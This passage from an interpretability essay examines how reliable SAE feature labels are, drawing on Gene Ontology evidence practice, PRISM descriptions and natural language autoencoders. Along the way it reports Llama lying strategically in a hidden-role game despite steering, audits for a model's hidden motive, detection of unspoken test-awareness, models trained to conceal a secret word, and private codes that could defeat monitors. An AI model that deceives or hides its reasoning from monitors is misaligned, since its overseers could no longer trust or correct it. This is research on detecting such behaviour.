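The features that didn't fire are not equally strong evidence against their labels. A feature for misinformation in the news wouldn't be expected to fire on a bluff in a game, so its inactivity is consistent with its label. It is more surprising that "deception and betrayal" didn't fire, because the game record is about hidden loyalties and a law against lying, and even a feature that only detects text about deception might have been expected to respond. The label of the one feature that fired fits the situation, since the model was keeping a secret.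 A monitor could have used that feature to catch these lies, but the feature would presumably also fire on harmless secrets, which are far more common in ordinary conversation.

In the steering experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched Goodfire's directory for features with labels about deception and changed their strength while Llama played a version of the game with snails and slugs. None of the more than 100 features they tried stopped the lying. Llama still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with the features at their minimum of −1. The steering tool itself was working, since the team could use a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" to keep the model from mentioning bananas.

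This result is evidence against the claim that any of these features controls lying in this game on its own. The labels may still correctly describe the texts that activate the features, since a feature for text about deception might have no influence on whether the model lies. Llama may also still have an internal signal for lying. It may have several ways to produce the same lie, just as GPT-2 small has backup heads for copying a name, and DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that strategic deception may be spread over many features.

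They contrast these failures with a test that did not use the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared the features active when it made the trade with those active when it refused. The two kinds of response formed separate clusters. But the features that differed most included "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reply that makes a trade contains different words from a reply that refuses, so the clusters may reflect only the difference in wording. Making an illegal trade is also not the same as lying about it. The test is therefore weak evidence that unlabelled activations can reveal deception.

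### The same word in both studies

Both teams steered Llama 3.3 70B with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It may well be the same feature, but a matching label doesn't prove it, since 101 features are labelled "plural nouns". Berg and colleagues made Llama say that it was conscious by suppressing the feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed theirs even further, but Llama still didn't admit that it was a slug.

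If the feature made the model deceive in general, suppressing it should have made the lie about the slugs less likely. The second result therefore weakens that reading of the label, which the argument against role-play depends on. It doesn't refute the reading, because the two experiments differ. The game gives the model a strong reason to lie, while the model is asked to answer the question about consciousness honestly. Berg and colleagues also kept the steering strength between −0.6 and +0.6, because Goodfire's features are reported to be most stable in that range, and DeLeeuw and colleagues went beyond it. A feature could also affect how a model describes itself without affecting its moves in a game.

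The two findings are easy to reconcile when they are described without the labels. Subtracting certain directions makes Llama more likely to claim consciousness, and subtracting another set, which may share one direction with the first, doesn't stop it from bluffing. The findings seem to conflict only if a reader takes "deception feature" to mean a part of the model that makes it dishonest. A later paper would repeat that interpretation if it cited the first study as evidence that suppressing deception features makes a model honest, even though the experiment on the slugs had already given a reason to doubt it.

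## Ways to test and record where a label holds

Many errors in gene databases lasted because labels became separated from their evidence. The Gene Ontology (GO) is designed to keep labels and evidence together, and its methods could be adapted for neural networks.

### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

The table lists five of the evidence codes that GO attaches to its labels, with the nearest equivalent for a model component.

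| Code | Basis of the gene's label | Nearest equivalent for a model component |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test of the function | A test on texts chosen to check the label |
| IMP | The effects of a mutation in the gene | Ablation or steering |
| ISS | Similarity to another gene, as judged by a curator | A label copied from a similar feature after a person compared the two |
| IEA | Software, with no curator checking the individual label | An auto-interpretation label that nobody has reviewed |
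| ND | None, because a curator looked for evidence and found nothing | A component that a researcher tried to label and couldn't |

Each GO label also has a reference, and a label based on similarity should name the gene it came from. GO's guidelines tell curators to infer a function only from genes with experimental evidence, so that they don't copy labels that were themselves copied.

Users can filter labels by code, for example to train a prediction program only on tested functions. Jones et al. and Škunca et al. also used the codes to estimate errors.

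However, an evidence code records the kind of evidence, not its quality. Many users treated the codes as grades and discarded all labels assigned by software, although these proved at least as reliable as labels that curators had assigned without experiments. A code also can't show whether an experiment tested the claim in the label. For example, the paper on the *E. coli* relative of DAL3 reported an experiment on the protein's shape, not its reaction.

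Kasif and Roberts want every predicted label to have a provenance link back to an experiment. Their COMBREX project tried a simple version, in which a program searched for a similar protein with solid experimental evidence for the same function. Such a protein does not always exist, and finding one doesn't prove the prediction. Kasif and Roberts also explain that the record has to include every step between the label and the original experiment. Suppose gene B got its label from gene A, which someone had tested, and gene C got its label from B. If a later test shows that B does something else, C's label loses its support, but a record that links C directly to A would not show this.

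### A record for one neuron

A record for a model component needs the same information, plus the exact model and the contexts in which someone tested the label. The record below is for the GPT-2 XL neuron that Kopf and colleagues used to illustrate PRISM, their labelling method.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | GPT-2 XL, layer 47, neuron 3815 |
| Claim | Activates on several kinds of text, including quantities with time periods, and indefinite articles |
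| Kind of evidence | Descriptions that a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote from strongly activating excerpts |
| Contexts tested | English web pages, in excerpts of 512 tokens, from the top 1% by average activation |
| Contexts not tested | Other languages, weaker activations |
| Effects on the output | Not tested |
| Known failures | An OpenAI list from 2023 marked the neuron as possibly responding to one kind of thing |
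| Copied from | Nothing; the descriptions are new |

Someone who wants to find dates in French contracts can see from this record that nobody has tested the neuron on French. "Not tested" is more useful than an empty field, which could also mean that someone ran a test and forgot to enter the result. Anyone can download GPT-2 XL and run the missing tests.

Records for other components need a few more details. The record for an SAE feature has to identify the exact dictionary file, because retraining produces different features. If someone copied the label from an older dictionary, the record should give the old feature's number and how similar the two features' directions are. The record for a steering result should include the steering strengths tried, and the record for an attention head should list which of Quirke's four kinds of evidence support its label.

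Recording where a label holds still leaves open how much evidence is enough. The web page *Case Study* proposes a standard with 27 criteria drawn from the philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Under this standard, researchers should state in advance what result would refute a label. A "deception" feature, for instance, should stay inactive on sarcasm and fiction, and steering with it should not change unrelated behaviour. The standard also includes checking whether another label would fit the evidence equally well.

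By these criteria, *Case Study* places typical SAE features between its two lowest levels, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". Even for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which clearly changes Claude's output, it considers the side effects and the range of suitable prompts largely unknown. Some of its general complaints are out of date, since several groups have now measured how often features recur in retrained dictionaries, and Mueller and colleagues measured the side effects of steering. *Case Study* also gives no evidence that labels meeting more of the criteria hold up better in new contexts. The criteria are most useful as questions for an auditor deciding whether a safety claim can rely on a particular feature.

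### Giving a component several descriptions

One fix is to allow each component several labels. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a component's activations, sorts them into five groups of similar texts, and writes a description for each group.

To score a description of a component, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit the description. They calculated how often one of these texts activated the component more than a text from a random set of 1,000. A useless description should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

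| Components | Earlier method | Average of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates the method's advantage, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. With only ten texts per description, a useless description's score has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The neurons' scores are clearly above that level, but the SAE features' scores are not. So for neurons, PRISM usually finds at least one good description that a single label might miss. But on average the five descriptions score no better than the earlier method, so a directory that listed all five without scores would add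 many poor descriptions along with the good one.

PRISM also always uses five groups, so it can split one meaning into five or miss a sixth meaning. All five descriptions still come from a single collection of English web pages.

One description may be enough for many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) grouped a neuron's activations by the components that cause and use them, rather than by the topic of the text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

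AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The replacement test is better evidence for a label than a detection score because the rest of the model has to run on the values predicted from the label.

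### Testing again in the new context

A team that plans to rely on a few features can test them on its own material. To check what each feature responds to, the team needs a sample of texts that contain the labelled concept, to count misses, and a sample of texts on which the feature fired, to count false alarms.

Suppose each sample has 50 texts, a person needs 15 seconds to judge a text, and a language model reads 200 tokens to judge one. The table compares a dozen features with two whole dictionaries, one of those Karne used for Gemma and the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

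| Features to test | Texts | Time for a person | Tokens for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 5 hours | 240,000 |
| 16,384 | 1.6 million | 3.4 working years | 330 million |
| 34 million | 3.4 billion | about 7,100 working years | 680 billion |

So a dozen features would take one person less than a day. McCann's test against similar features takes about 32 times as much compute as detection, but would still need only about 8 million tokens. Writing new PRISM descriptions for the dozen would take 60 requests to a language model, with up to about 600,000 tokens of excerpts. Retesting a whole dictionary for every new context makes little sense, since most of its features will never matter to the team.

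Fifty texts are enough to reveal a large failure but not a small one. If a feature fires on 80% of all relevant texts, the share measured in a sample of 50 will usually fall between about 69% and 91%. Finding the texts can take longer than judging them. If one text in 1,000 contains a threat, the team would have to look through about 50,000 to find 50 threats. Searching for words such as "kill" would be quicker but would leave out the threats that a feature is most likely to miss.

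A feature's effects on the model's output need a separate test. Steering with 12 features at three strengths on 20 prompts produces 720 replies, and a team needs another 720 from steering with random directions for comparison.

Retesting also means that a team needs the original labels only to find candidates. It can search a directory for "deception", take the 20 features it returns, and judge them only by their behaviour on its own texts. A wrong label then wastes a few minutes instead of distorting a result. But the search will miss any useful feature whose label doesn't mention deception. To find those, the team can rank all the features by how differently they activate on examples with and without deception. The two sets of examples have to be closely matched in wording, or the team will find features that respond to the wording instead of the deception, as DeLeeuw and colleagues may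 have done with their insider trades.

### Describing each activation afresh

Another approach is to have a tool describe the model's activations anew each time instead of relying on stored labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from this text alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, English text replaces the SAE's dictionary, so there are no entries to label later.

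Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Further training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor. The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

This score is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

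The descriptions helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors tried to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

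The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that statements were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check these statements against the text, but statements that attribute suspicions or intentions to the model are much harder to check.

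They also used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. As with "deception" features, a description may reflect the subject of a conversation rather than the model's own state. However, the signs became rarer when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the tool detects suspicion.

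A false description can still allow good reconstruction. The text could work as a code that identifies an activation without describing it, as a shelf number does for a library book. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewording the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the tool seems to depend mostly on ordinary meaning. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that in an artificial setting with known answers, verbalizers and reconstructors regularly developed private codes based on false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started the training with implausible summaries instead of sensible ones, and the resulting tool reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

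A related tool by Chalnev picked the right activation out of 1,000 from its description 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the tool's two halves work together, not that the descriptions are good.

It is unclear whether more training makes the false statements more common. Their rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details became more common in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations that fit a description. This slowed the increase in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

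Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that turning activations into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that do this translation are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey considers the work urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

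### What fresh descriptions still assume

Fresh descriptions avoid the common mistake of applying an old label to a new text without checking that it fits, but all four assumptions of label reuse still recur in some form.

The first was that the label was originally correct. Every description is a new label and may be wrong. One verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so they may also share a flaw, as the labels in a directory can.

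The second was that the label belongs to the same component. Each of these tools reads one layer of one model, so using it on a later version assumes that that layer's activations still mean the same thing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word. When the tool described the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, it revealed the word in most cases. This is encouraging, but finding one planted word is easier than describing every change.

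The third assumption, that the component responds to the same things, now applies to the verbalizer. It was trained on text like that used to train language models, and may do worse on other material, such as Serbian written in Cyrillic.

The fourth concerns effects, because a description doesn't show what later layers do with an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in one case by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem. They turned both versions back into activations and steered with the difference, and Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. The experiment showed that the description had captured something that affects the output.

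The amount of computation required also limits the method. Anthropic reports that the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens. An SAE feature takes far less computation to check, so a team could check features first and have the tool describe only the tokens where they activate. This would not recover anything that the features miss.

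### How strict the records should be

Some researchers may object that labels were only ever working hypotheses. A person exploring a model can look at hundreds of features in an afternoon, and would look at far fewer if they had to fill in an eight-field form for each one. Researchers usually discover a wrong guess when the next experiment fails. The case of the Russian answers supports this view, because a tool whose output often includes made-up details still helped researchers find the cause. If the hint had been wrong, they would have searched the training data, found nothing and lost some time.

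This is a good argument against requiring tests for every label, but a weaker one against keeping records. Software can fill in most of the fields when it writes the label, because it already has the model, the dictionary, the texts and the name of the labelling program. People only need to add the contexts they have tested and any failures they find.

Readers also need to be able to tell that a label is a hypothesis. Kasif and Roberts quote Charles Darwin, who thought that false facts do lasting harm to science, while false views do little because people enjoy disproving them. A label in a directory starts as a view, but it begins to look like a fact when a later paper cites it without mentioning that a program wrote it from a few excerpts.

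How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. If the team with the chat assistant only wants ideas about why the assistant apologises so much, the "apologies" label is good enough. If the team wants to subtract the feature in the live product, it should first test how doing so changes the assistant's replies, in both languages and at the strength it plans to use. Before publishing the claim that Spanish speakers receive fewer apologies, the team should collect 50 Spanish apologies, count how many the feature misses, and report that number next to the result.
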